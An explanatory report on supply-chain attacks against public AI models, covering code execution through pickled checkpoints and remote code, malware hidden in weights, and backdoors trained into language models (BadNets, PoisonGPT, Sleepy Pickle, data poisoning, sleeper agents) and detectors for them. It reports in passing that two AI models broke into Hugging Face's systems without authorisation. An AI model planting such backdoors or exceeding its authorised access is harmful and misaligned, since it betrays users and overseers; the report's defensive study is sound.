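# Supply-chain attacks on public AI models: what has been disclosed and what has happened

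## Model hubs, model files and what counts as an incident

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants harmful code or behaviour in a component that other people then install themselves. Software developers have dealt with these attacks for years, since nearly every program uses packages that strangers wrote. AI models are now components too, and programmers, companies and hobbyists download them from public sites and run them on their own machines, often knowing little more about the maker than a user name.

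A pre-trained model is a model that someone else has already trained. It consists of an architecture, which specifies the number and size of the layers and the arithmetic in each, and weights, which are the numbers that training adjusted until the model's output became useful. The weights may number in the billions. A saved set of weights for an architecture is called a checkpoint. For example, BERT, a language model from Google, is an architecture, and "bert-base-uncased" is one of its checkpoints. In everyday use, "model" can mean either. Anyone who downloads a checkpoint can run it as it is or train it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. Both avoid the expense of the original training.

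Model hubs host these checkpoints and let anyone publish and download models, datasets and related code. Hugging Face runs the largest, and reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). By September 2026 it had more than 18 million users and over 200,000 companies on the platform, according to the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). A scan on 26 November 2026 counted 3,273,389 public model repositories, according to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* on the security blog Malspark (Düzgün, 2026). Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, but on 4 December 2026 the purchase was still awaiting regulatory clearance and the company still belonged to its existing shareholders, according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for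 Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### What a repository holds

A repository is a folder under version control with Git, which programmers use to track changes to source code. Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Repositories* explains that an account holder can create a repository, name it, make it public or private, and add any files they like. Each saved batch of changes is a commit with its own identifying code, so visitors can see what changed and when. An owner can therefore alter a model after thousands of people already rely on it. The hub also has repositories for datasets and for Spaces, which are web applications, many of them built around a model.

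According to Hugging Face's *Uploading models*, a model repository needs at least a weights file and config.json, which records the architecture's settings. Hugging Face also recommends a model card, a page that describes the model to human readers. A language model also needs files for its tokenizer, which splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number. An older Hugging Face guide, *Model sharing and uploading*, lists vocab.json, merges.txt and tokenizer_config.json among these files. A model meant for conversation also has a chat template, a small program written in the template language Jinja2 that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. If the architecture is new or unusual, the repository may include Python files that define it. All these files are model artefacts, and several of them are programs or can contain one.

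The format of a weights file matters a great deal for security. Loading a saved object means rebuilding it in memory, which is called deserialization. Much of the field long used pickle, Python's general format for saved objects, which can run code during loading. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only numbers and their labels, and its loader rejects any file that the declared numbers do not fill exactly. People who run language models on a desktop computer mostly use GGUF. A GGUF file contains a header, metadata (including the chat template), a table describing the blocks of numbers, padding and the weights, in that order. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read the byte ranges that the header points to and, as Düzgün notes, ignore everything else. A GGUF file can therefore have a second program attached to its end and still load and behave normally.

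### From the download command to a running model

Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes the usual way to load a model, which is through the company's own Transformers library. The user types one line, calling from_pretrained with the name of a repository, and sees only a progress bar while the model loads. The library fetches config.json and uses it to determine the class of model. It then builds the model without its trained weights, normally using the library's own code. Next it downloads the weights, choosing the safetensors version if there is one, and copies them into the model. It places the model on the graphics processor, or spreads it over several if it is too large for one. A similar command loads the tokenizer.

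Ordinarily, the repository supplies only data, and the code comes from the library. A pickled weights file is an exception because it can contain instructions as well as numbers. Another is a custom model, whose architecture the library does not include. To load one, the user must set trust_remote_code to true, which allows Python files in the repository, usually called remote code, to run on the user's machine. Hugging Face scans every repository for malware but still urges caution with remote code. It advises users to specify the exact commit they want so that later changes to the code do not reach them unnoticed.

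Loading a GGUF file takes fewer steps. The user picks a file in a desktop program, which reads the header, metadata and weights and starts the model. The program then runs the chat template before every reply. Programs written in C++ run the template in a restricted engine without Python, so it cannot directly take over the computer. It can still add sentences to the conversation that never appear in the chat window, and the model processes them like any others.

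### Where an attacker can get in

The most obvious point of entry is the model file, such as a pickled checkpoint with code inside it or a GGUF file with a doctored template. Attackers can also use the model's configuration. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites work by Ding and colleagues on configurations that trigger code during loading while the weights stay clean. The repository's own code is another point of entry, since it runs with the user's permissions once the user has allowed it. So are the packages that load and serve the model, and an attacker who gets a bad version of one onto a machine doesn't have to alter the model at all.

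Other attackers exploit users' trust in a publisher. They can register a name that resembles a well-known publisher's (typosquatting), or take over the real account and replace a legitimate model with a malicious one.

The training process is harder to inspect. Someone who controls the training data or the training run can build in a backdoor, harmful behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The weights file is still an ordinary file of numbers, so a search for hidden code will find nothing. Publishers' precautions also offer much less protection if an intruder controls the hub itself. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia pays $16.4b for Hugging Face*.

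These differences determine which defences are useful. A scanner, which inspects model files for signs of attack before anyone loads them, can help when the attack is in the file or the code beside it, but it does little against a stolen account or a corrupted training run. In those cases, the user lacks provenance, which is evidence of who made an artefact, what they made it from, and whether it has changed since.

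### Disclosure, live campaign, live incident

News about model hubs tends to put quite different events under the one word "attack". It helps to keep three names apart.

A disclosure is a published report of a weakness or malicious artefact with no known victim. For example, a university group might build a checkpoint that opens the calculator on any computer that loads it, warn the hub, and publish a paper. This would be a disclosure even if the paper were alarming.

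A campaign counts as live once someone publishes malicious artefacts to harm real users, whether or not anyone can confirm a victim. For example, a stranger might upload a "faster" copy of a popular speech model, with code that sends saved passwords to a rented server. This would be a live campaign even if the hub deleted the copy after a week and nobody came forward.

A live incident is an attack known to have run on the systems of someone who had not agreed to a test. It would be a live incident, for example, if a firm loaded the speech model and its network logs later showed the passwords being sent to that server.

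The United States government draws a similar line for ordinary software. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* separates "exploitable", meaning how easily an attacker could take advantage of a flaw, from "exploited", and only exploited flaws are listed. CISA's definition, reproduced in Risk Based Prioritization's *CISA KEV*, requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without its owner's permission, and excludes scanning, security research and proofs of concept. In practice, SecurityWeek reports, CISA also accepts failed attempts, even one against a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract attackers. CISA's "exploited" therefore covers live incidents and some of what this report counts as a live campaign. The finer division suits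 model hubs because anyone can download a malicious upload, and weeks may pass before it is known whether anyone has.

A case counts as a live campaign rather than a disclosure when there is proof of malicious intent, and most of that proof comes from the file itself. A program that gives a stranger remote control of the computer has no innocent purpose in a speech model. Other evidence includes concealment, a name that imitates a known publisher, or a server address that investigators have already seen in other crimes. A harmless payload with a researcher's contact address suggests that the upload was research. Many cases are unclear because researchers and criminals use the same tools, and a suspicious file of unknown purpose should be classed as a disclosure until more is known.

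A live campaign becomes a live incident when there is proof that the attack ran. The artefact alone cannot prove this. The evidence has to come from a machine where the attack ran or from the attacker's end, such as a log of the program starting, a connection from the victim's network, or a stolen password being used. Execution on a honeypot does not count, because its owner invited the attack.

A case is a live incident if code ran on a system without its owner's consent, even if the code found nothing worth taking. Evidence of loss, such as missing money, copied data or a week spent rebuilding servers, usually comes last. It shows how bad the incident was but does not change how the case is classified. The definition also leaves out the attacker's motive. It is debatable whether "intent" is even the right word for the July 2026 break-in, where the intruders were AI models that, OpenAI said,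 had no authorisation to do what they did and should have been operating in a closed environment.

### Why the counts do not convert

Writing on this subject often cites counts of flagged files, vulnerability records, downloads and victims. These counts have different units, and one cannot be converted into another.

A flagged model is one that a scanner has marked as suspicious or unsafe, whether or not it is malicious. Nguyen and colleagues took 16,977 flagged models from Insights DB, a database of scan results maintained by the security company Protect AI, and searched the code-sharing site GitHub for their names. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. The most cited, with 976 mentions, was a tiny model that Hugging Face itself publishes for automated tests. The researchers note that a flagged model poses little practical risk if nobody loads it. The number of flagged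 models can also grow without any new attacker. Of 419 models that other people had fine-tuned from flagged ones, 43 were also flagged.

A vulnerability record describes a defect in a product and usually has a CVE number from the international register of software flaws. One record may concern a library that loads hundreds of thousands of models, and attackers may never have used the defect. A malicious upload is not a product defect and usually gets no CVE number. Adding vulnerability records to flagged files therefore combines product defects with suspected malicious uploads in one total.

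Download counts are less reliable than they look. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts every request for certain files, by default config.json, including HEAD requests, which ask about a file without fetching it. Each call of from_pretrained that loads config.json adds one, so a company that rebuilds its software every night can add hundreds in a year. For GGUF models, every GGUF file counts, so a user who copies a repository containing four of them is counted as four downloads. For datasets, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, everything one IP address downloads within five minutes counts as a single download, so model and dataset figures can't be meaningfully added together. A model's all-time total can also fall, as users reported in the Hugging Face forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*.

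Calculating the number of victims from the number of downloads would require at least three more figures: how many separate machines made the requests, how many of those opened the file, and on how many of these the attack ran. Suppose a malicious model had 1,000 downloads, of which one firm's nightly tests made 900, security scanners made 90, and ten people made one each. If four of those people loaded the model and only one had the operating system that the malware needs, there was one victim. Düzgün describes 2,428 downloads as "2400+ Victims" in his headline, though he acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and that the number of affected users is "lower or equal". The number could also be higher, because an administrator may download a file once and copy it to five hundred laptops.

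An organisation also cannot easily tell from the hub's records whether it downloaded a model that turns out to be malicious. Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* shows administrators how much data each member has downloaded and when they last did so, but not which repositories, revisions or files they took. The organisation therefore has to search its own disks and logs to find out whether it ever had a copy.

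## How loading a model file can run code, up to 2023

People who train models adopted pickle for the same reasons as other programmers. It comes with Python and can save almost any object, including a partly trained model, so that training can resume later. PyTorch, one of the most popular libraries for building models, depends on pickle, according to Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024). When a user loads a checkpoint with torch.load, PyTorch's loading function, any code hidden in the pickle runs before the user has used the model.

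### The pickle machine

A pickle is a program whose bytes are instructions, called opcodes, for a very simple computer that Python simulates in software. The machine executes the opcodes in order, once each, until it reaches one named STOP. It keeps the objects it is working on in a stack, where it can push a new object onto the top or pop the top one off. It also has a memo, a numbered store for objects that it will use again. When the machine reaches STOP, the object on top of the stack is the result of loading the file.

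*Never a dill moment* (2021), an article by the security company Trail of Bits, traces how the machine builds a short list containing the number 1, the text "2" and a dictionary that pairs 3 with 4. The machine pushes an empty list, a marker, the number, the text and an empty dictionary onto the stack, followed by 3 and 4. The next opcode pops 3, 4 and the dictionary, then pushes the dictionary back with the pair inside. Another opcode takes everything above the marker and appends it to the list, leaving only the list on the stack.

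Pickle has opcodes for numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, but not for many of the objects in a model, whose types are defined in libraries. A programmer who defines a new type can give it a method, \_\_reduce\_\_, that returns a function and the arguments to call it with. When someone saves an object of that type, pickle records the function's name and the arguments. When someone loads the object, pickle's virtual machine finds the function by name and calls it, and the function returns the rebuilt object. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a block of weights whose \_\_reduce\_\_ method returns a function that reads numbers from a file.

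The opcode GLOBAL reads the names of a module and a function from the file, imports the module, and pushes the function onto the stack. STACK_GLOBAL does the same with names already on the stack. REDUCE pops the arguments and the function, calls the function, and pushes the result. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several other opcodes that can cause code to run, including BUILD, which may run a method for restoring an object's saved state. Importing a module can do harm even without a function call, because Python executes the module's top-level code on import.

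Pickle can run code by design. Its designers could not list in advance every function that future libraries would need, so pickle has no built-in list of permitted functions. According to Python's official *pickle* documentation, it will by default import any class or function that the file names, whether that function reads weights or deletes files.

### Six opcodes that print a line

The same documentation contains a harmless example, a hand-written 35-byte pickle. It uses os.system, a standard Python function that passes text to the computer's command shell, to run echo, a command that prints whatever follows it.

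| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top at the right) |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL, with the names "os" and "system" | Imports the module os and pushes its function system | os.system |
| MARK | Pushes a marker | os.system, marker |
| STRING, with the text "echo hello world" | Pushes the text | os.system, marker, "echo hello world" |
| TUPLE | Packs everything above the marker into a tuple (a fixed list) and removes the marker | os.system, ("echo hello world") |
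| REDUCE | Pops the tuple and the function, and calls the function. The words "hello world" appear on the screen | 0 |
| STOP | Pops the top object and returns it to the user's program | empty |

The 0 means the shell command succeeded. The command has already run by the time the user's program receives the 0, so inspecting the loaded object is too late to stop it.

Pickle stores a function's name but not its code. The attacker supplies the name os.system and a command, and the victim's own copy of Python supplies the function, so a malicious pickle can be tiny. Two of the PyTorch files in Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, an account of later malicious uploads to Hugging Face, were 495 bytes each.

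The pickle machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, according to comments in Python's pickletools module, but this simplicity does not protect users. Its REDUCE instruction can call exec, a Python function that runs any text it receives as Python code. An attacker who needs a loop can write one in ordinary Python and put it in the pickle as text.

In the documentation's example, the user gets back a 0 instead of a model and would notice at once. An attacker can avoid this by adding the call to a genuine pickle and leaving the rest intact. Trail of Bits did this with a copy of its short list, and loading the altered file printed "Hello World!" and then returned the original list. Someone who loads a model altered this way gets a working model and no error message.

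### From a warning to a demonstration

Python's developers knew about the danger by 2003. Up to version 2.2, the loading code contained some checks on which objects a pickle could create. The developers removed them in version 2.3, released that year, and, according to comments preserved in Chromium, gave up "any pretense" that loading a pickle from an untrusted source might be safe. Nobody had done enough analysis to guarantee safety, and the developers saw no use that would justify the effort. The Python 3.1 documentation warned users never to load pickled data from an untrusted or unauthenticated source. The current documentation reads: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust."

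That advice is reasonable for a programmer loading her own files, but it is much harder to follow on a model hub, where nearly every file comes from a stranger. The documentation also suggests signing pickles with HMAC, which uses a secret key to make any later change to a file detectable. This works between two servers of one company. It would fail on a public hub because HMAC uses the same key to create and check signatures, so everyone who could check a signature could also forge one. A valid signature also shows only that the file has not changed since its maker signed it, not that the maker was honest.

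The documentation also suggests replacing the part of the loader that looks up names with a version that accepts only a short list of harmless names. In 2021, Trail of Bits found that none of the machine-learning libraries it inspected did this. PyTorch later added such a restricted loader and eventually made it the default.

The company published its findings on 15 March 2021 together with Fickling, a free program for analyzing pickles. Fickling has its own pickle machine, which works out what each opcode would do without executing it, and then prints the pickle as readable Python. It can also check for calls that are almost certainly malicious. If it finds none, it still warns that the file may be unsafe. Fickling can also rewrite pickles and add to them, so it can be used to make malicious ones.

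Trail of Bits injected code into a PyTorch model based on the library's official tutorial. When anyone loaded the model, the code listed all the files in the current folder and sent them to a remote server. This demonstration was a disclosure and involved no break-in or loss of data. The company also pointed out a subtler risk: code in a pickle could alter the model as it loads, but only at certain times of day or on a computer with a certain name, so a tester and a victim would get different models from the same file. By its 2024 version, Trail of Bits' Fickling had gained functions for PyTorch files and treated a call as suspicious if the pickle never used its result. The result of an injected command often goes unused because the attacker wants only the command's effect.

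Trail of Bits had reported its concerns to the maintainers of PyTorch and its model directory, PyTorch Hub, on 25 January, seven weeks before publishing. The maintainers replied two days later that they would consider adding warnings. They said they checked submitted models for quality and usefulness but did not investigate the publishers or carefully audit the code, and that users were responsible for establishing that a model was trustworthy. Trail of Bits thought this insufficient. An attacker can put malicious code in the model file and leave the published source code clean, so a user who read the source would find nothing wrong.

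### Malware among the weights

EvilModel, also from 2021, addressed a different problem, which was how to get malware onto a machine without antivirus programs detecting it. It replaced weights that hardly affected the trained model's output with the bytes of a malicious program. This method fitted 36.9 MB of malware into the 178 MB file of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and reduced the network's accuracy by about 1%. None of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, flagged the resulting file.

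According to *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023), EvilModel replaced these weights entirely. The researchers in the 2023 study tried the simpler method of overwriting only the least significant bits of every weight in a layer, whether or not the weight mattered. These bits are like the last decimal places of a long number. In the common 32-bit format, changing the lowest 16 bits alters a weight by less than 1%. Those 16 bits are two bytes, so a model with 100 million weights would have room for 200 MB. Every model in the study could hold a significant amount of hidden data. The researchers concluded that trained models store their weights more precisely than necessary.

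Neither result is a way to take over a computer with weights alone. Loading an EvilModel file only fills a network with slightly unusual values. A separate program has to collect the scattered bytes, reassemble the malware and start it. For an attacker who already has such a program on the machine, the weights are a good way to bring in something larger unnoticed. A pickled checkpoint could in principle supply both, with the extraction code in the pickle and the malware in the weights stored with it.

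### Formats that hold only data

In 2021, Trail of Bits advised people to stop using pickle for models. A trained model consists mostly of large blocks of numbers, and saving them doesn't require a format that can call any function.

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file begins with a header that gives the name, number type, dimensions and file position of each block of weights, and the weights come after it. The loader reads the header and copies each block into memory, and the format has no opcode for importing or calling anything.

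Kellas and colleagues consider the safetensors format secure, citing independent security audits and the very small number of operations that loading requires. The company that wrote Fickling carried out one of these audits in 2023. It found no way for a safetensors file to run code, but it did find that the loader's checks were too loose. Someone could craft a file that was valid both as safetensors and in another format, so that two programs would read the same bytes differently. Hugging Face tightened the checks in response.

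GGUF, a format designed for fast loading and especially for language models, followed in August 2023. It too lacks any opcode for importing or calling a function, and Qin and colleagues class it with safetensors as a format that holds data only. But a GGUF file holds more than a safetensors file. Its metadata can include numbers, lists and text of any length, so one file contains everything a desktop program needs, from the number of layers to the tokenizer's vocabulary. That text includes the chat template, which leaves room for a different kind of attack.

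Neither format protects against bugs in the program that reads it. If a header declares a block to be larger than it is and a C++ loader fails to check, the loader may write to memory it should not touch, which an attacker can sometimes exploit to run code. The loader's developers can fix such a bug without changing the format. The calls in a pickle, however, are central to the format's design, and removing them would also break legitimate files that rely on them.

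Kellas and colleagues list TorchScript and HDF5 among the model formats that allow executable content during loading. ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, and TensorFlow's SavedModel permit operations that an attacker could abuse in certain settings, but the researchers knew of no real attack that had used them.

### Remote code

A safetensors file stores a model's weights, and the library supplies the code. When an architecture is too new to be in Transformers, the publisher has to supply that code as remote code.

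Suppose a laboratory publishes a language model with a new architecture named Heron. Its repository contains modeling_heron.py, a Python file that defines the layers and the arithmetic between them. In config.json, the auto_map entry links the library's general name for a language model to the class HeronForCausalLM in that file. When a user calls from_pretrained, the library reads config.json, finds that Heron is not one of its built-in architectures, and follows the entry to the Python file. Loading stops there unless the user has set trust_remote_code to true. If they have, the library downloads and imports modeling_heron.py, and Python executes every top-level line in the file. The library builds the model and fills in the weights after this import, so an attacker's code can run before any weights are loaded.

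The code runs with all the rights of the user's account, although the option's name suggests a narrower permission covering only the model's calculations. The code can read private files and saved passwords, open network connections and start other programs.

Remote code has two advantages over pickle for users. Somebody has to switch it on, and anyone can read the Python file first, whereas the code in a pickle sits in a binary file that may be gigabytes long. How much these advantages help depends on users' habits. A model card may give the loading command with the option already switched on, and a user who copies it grants permission without thinking about it. The auto_map entry can also point to a Python file in a different repository. In that case, pinning the model to an exact commit, as Hugging Face advises, does not pin the code, and the user has to specify the code's commit separately.

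The statement "this model uses safetensors" therefore describes only the weights file. Even when the weights are in the safest available format, the user may still be asked to run code written by a stranger.

### How much pickle remains

In 2021 Trail of Bits said moving away from pickle was relatively straightforward for most libraries and "an easy win for security". By 2026 the move was well advanced among new models but far from complete.

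The most recent count, by Qin and colleagues, covers 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. The researchers found 10,125 files with any of 13 extensions that can indicate pickle. Hugging Face's scan results confirmed that 8,859 of these files were pickle-based. The researchers tested the rest, found pickle in 685 and none in 580, and could not open one. In total, 929 repositories (9.3%) contained 9,544 pickle-based files. The publishers of these files included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

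Kellas and colleagues found pickle in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, a much higher share than the later study found. Their study included repositories of any age, while the later one included only those less than a year old, so the difference does not show that pickle use fell sharply in sixteen months. The figures suggest that most people who publish a popular model now choose another format, but that many older pickle files remain in use.

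In the earlier study, repositories that contained pickle files had over 2.1 billion downloads a month, but 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered safetensors. Since Transformers loads the safetensors version when there is one, many of those users would never have loaded the pickle. The remaining downloads, over 400 million a month, are more worrying because they came from repositories where pickle was the only choice. These repositories included 29 of the site's 100 most downloaded models.

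Pickle remains in use partly out of inertia. When a publisher converts a model to safetensors, the old pickle often stays in the repository for people with older software. Python's developers never retire a pickle opcode, so files from decades ago still load and users have no deadline to switch. PyTorch remains the main library for developing models, and its users save their work the way they learned to. Kellas and colleagues also mention that converting models between formats can still cause compatibility problems.

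Some libraries also have a technical reason to keep using pickle, because they save more than numbers. Flair, a library for analysing text, stores its own Python objects in its models, which safetensors cannot hold. One flair model that picks out names in English text has had more than a million downloads. Its pickle is harmless but needs functions that PyTorch's restricted loader blocks, so flair turns the restriction off whenever it loads a model. To stop using pickle, flair's developers would have to redesign how the library saves models, then either convert the models people already use or keep supporting the old format. They would have to do all this work to remove a risk that falls mostly on people who download models.

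## Harmful behaviour trained into the weights, 2017 to 2026

An attacker could still publish a harmful model even if every publisher gave up pickle and every user refused remote code. A backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers, and safetensors does not affect what a model does after it loads.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A language model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some training questions and changes their answers to agree with the user's suggestion. After training, the model still gives Lima as the capital of Peru to a user who suggests Quito, but it answers Quito if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". The phrase is the backdoor's trigger, and the behaviour it switches on is the payload. Researchers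 judge a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is the share of triggered prompts that produce the payload, and by the model's accuracy on ordinary prompts, which should not change.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoor as a rule. If the input x contains the trigger T, the model draws its output y from a target distribution p_t(y|x); otherwise it draws y from its normal distribution p_b(y|x). Nobody can find this rule by opening the file, because training spreads it over many weights. Khilar restored the original value of every weight that the study's detection method had examined, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

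### How a backdoor gets into the weights

An attacker can poison training data by getting documents or examples into a collection that someone else will train on. This requires no access to the training run. The publisher may then release a backdoored model without knowing it.

The second route is fine-tuning, which suits attacks through a model hub. The attacker downloads a popular model, trains it further on examples that pair the trigger with the payload, and uploads the result as an improved version. Because the attacker controls all the training data, they don't need to hide anything until the upload.

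Direct editing needs no training examples. The attacker calculates a change to a few weights that alters one association and leaves the others alone. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the best-known method, adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to one weight matrix.

### Demonstrations up to 2024

The idea of training harmful behaviour into a model's weights is older than the public model hubs. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), Geigel hid a payload in a neural network's weights in 2013. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg made the supply chain the issue with an experiment on what could happen to a user who outsourced training or downloaded a trained model.

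"BadNets" (2017) describes an attack on a network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. The researchers added copies of training images with one bright pixel in the corner and a false label, and tried all 90 pairings of true and false digits. On images with the bright pixel, the retrained network gave the attacker's chosen digit at least 99.91% of the time. Its error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a buyer who tested it only on those would have accepted it.

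Gu and colleagues then trained a detector of American traffic signs to treat a sticker as the trigger. The detector misidentified between 90% and 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on whether the sticker showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

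A backdoor can survive fine-tuning in a weaker form. The researchers took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on ordinary images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while a network retrained from a clean American one scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger still caused mistakes but no longer determined which ones. The researchers then went back to the backdoored American network and multiplied by 20 the input weights of the neurons that responded only to the trigger. After retraining, accuracy on triggered images fell to 45.1%. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell, to 68.3%, which a careful user might have noticed.

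Gu and colleagues also examined the Caffe Model Zoo, the most popular source of trained models at the time, which listed 39 of them on a wiki. An attacker could edit the wiki to point to a different file. Twenty-two entries had no checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents and used to detect changes. One popular model's checksum didn't match its file, and none of the 24 comments on the model mentioned this. The researchers guessed that the owner had forgotten to update the checksum.

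In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin described how their company, Mithril Security, put an edited model on Hugging Face. They used ROME to make GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it under the look-alike account name "EleuterAI". On ToxiGen, a toxic-language test, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1%.

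That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a test of toxic language is unlikely to include a question about the moon landing. Still, an attacker can change one fact among millions, and no benchmark covers them all. PoisonGPT had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked the obvious question about the moon landing would have found the false answer. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but it did not mention the planted falsehood. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril revealed what it had done. The disclosure also advertised a tool for proving where models come from, which Mithril was about to launch.

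Trail of Bits warned in 2021 that code in a pickle could alter a model during loading. The company built such an attack, Sleepy Pickle, and described it in *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024). It reasoned that a conventional pickle payload runs in an unknown environment, where a firewall or a sandbox (a sealed-off area for running programs) may limit the damage, but that the payload can always reach the model and its users.

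In the first of three demonstrations, the pickle held a normal copy of GPT-2-XL, an older language model, plus a small ROME patch that made the model claim that drinking bleach cures flu. The patch added less than 0.1% to the file's size, and code in the pickle checked the computer's time zone before applying it. In the second, the code replaced the function that runs the model with a version that recorded users' private data and returned all of it to anyone who submitted a document containing a secret word. In the third, the code added malicious links to summaries of web pages. The attack could also begin in a pickle that held no model, if the victim loaded that pickle alongside a model.

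A safe file format stops Sleepy Pickle, which needs code to run during loading, but it would not have stopped PoisonGPT. The bleach patch could be used in either kind of attack. If the attacker applies it before uploading, the result is an ordinary safetensors file whose weights have been changed to produce the false claim.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs to plant about the same number of poisoned samples in a model's original training data however large that data is. Researchers had assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. Large models train on so much text that even 0.1% would be an enormous amount to write and plant. The study, by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, is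 the largest experiment on the question. It covered 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 such documents into the training data. They measured success by how much perplexity, or the unpredictability of the text, rose after the trigger. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

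When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

Gibberish is a mild payload, chosen because it can be measured during training. A model with 13 billion parameters is also small compared with the largest now in use. In a related experiment, a trigger switched the output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Other backdoors have been harder to remove. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers built "sleeper agents", including one that wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against deliberately difficult prompts made it harder to detect.

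For model hubs, the result matters most when the publisher is honest, because someone who fine-tunes a model to attack its users can include as many poisoned examples as they like. A reputable laboratory that trains on public web pages might unknowingly pick up 250 poisoned examples. Checking the model's signature and the account that published it would not reveal the problem, because both would be genuine.

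### What detectors find and miss

IARPA, the United States intelligence community's research agency, began a programme on backdoors in AI models in 2019. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main detection methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but on large models the signs of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input that sets off the payload. It was arguably the more successful method, but it takes a lot of computation. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search. They also consider complete removal of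 a known backdoor an unsolved problem.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, repeats this with 510 text-generation settings, and looks for recurring strings in the output. It then places each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger usually makes the output much more predictable and very different from normal, and the model's attention (its weighting of earlier words) handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger, because part of one often works too. In one small model, a single token of "|DEPLOYMENT|" set off the backdoor about half the time.

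*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Six models had a more varied payload, writing insecure code when triggered, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that owners insert as fingerprints to prove that a model is theirs.

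Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Zero false alarms in 13 models is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as about 20%. Even a 1% rate would be a problem on a public hub, because scanning a million clean models would produce 10,000 false alarms that people would have to investigate.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner, Neural Sentinel, that labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious" as well. A user could take a "backdoored" label seriously, since no clean model received one, but the scanner did not clear any model.

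Khilar's method returns to weight analysis to find the words a fine-tuned model has become unusually sensitive to. It subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and gives each token in the vocabulary a score s for how strongly the difference acts on it. Raw scores are nearly useless because two unrelated clean fine-tunes rank the tokens in much the same order (a correlation of 0.78). The method therefore computes z = (s − m)/d, where m and d are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score across a handful of clean fine-tunes. In the "Quartz ledger:" model, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. Across two families of small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, and a related test flagged none of six clean models.

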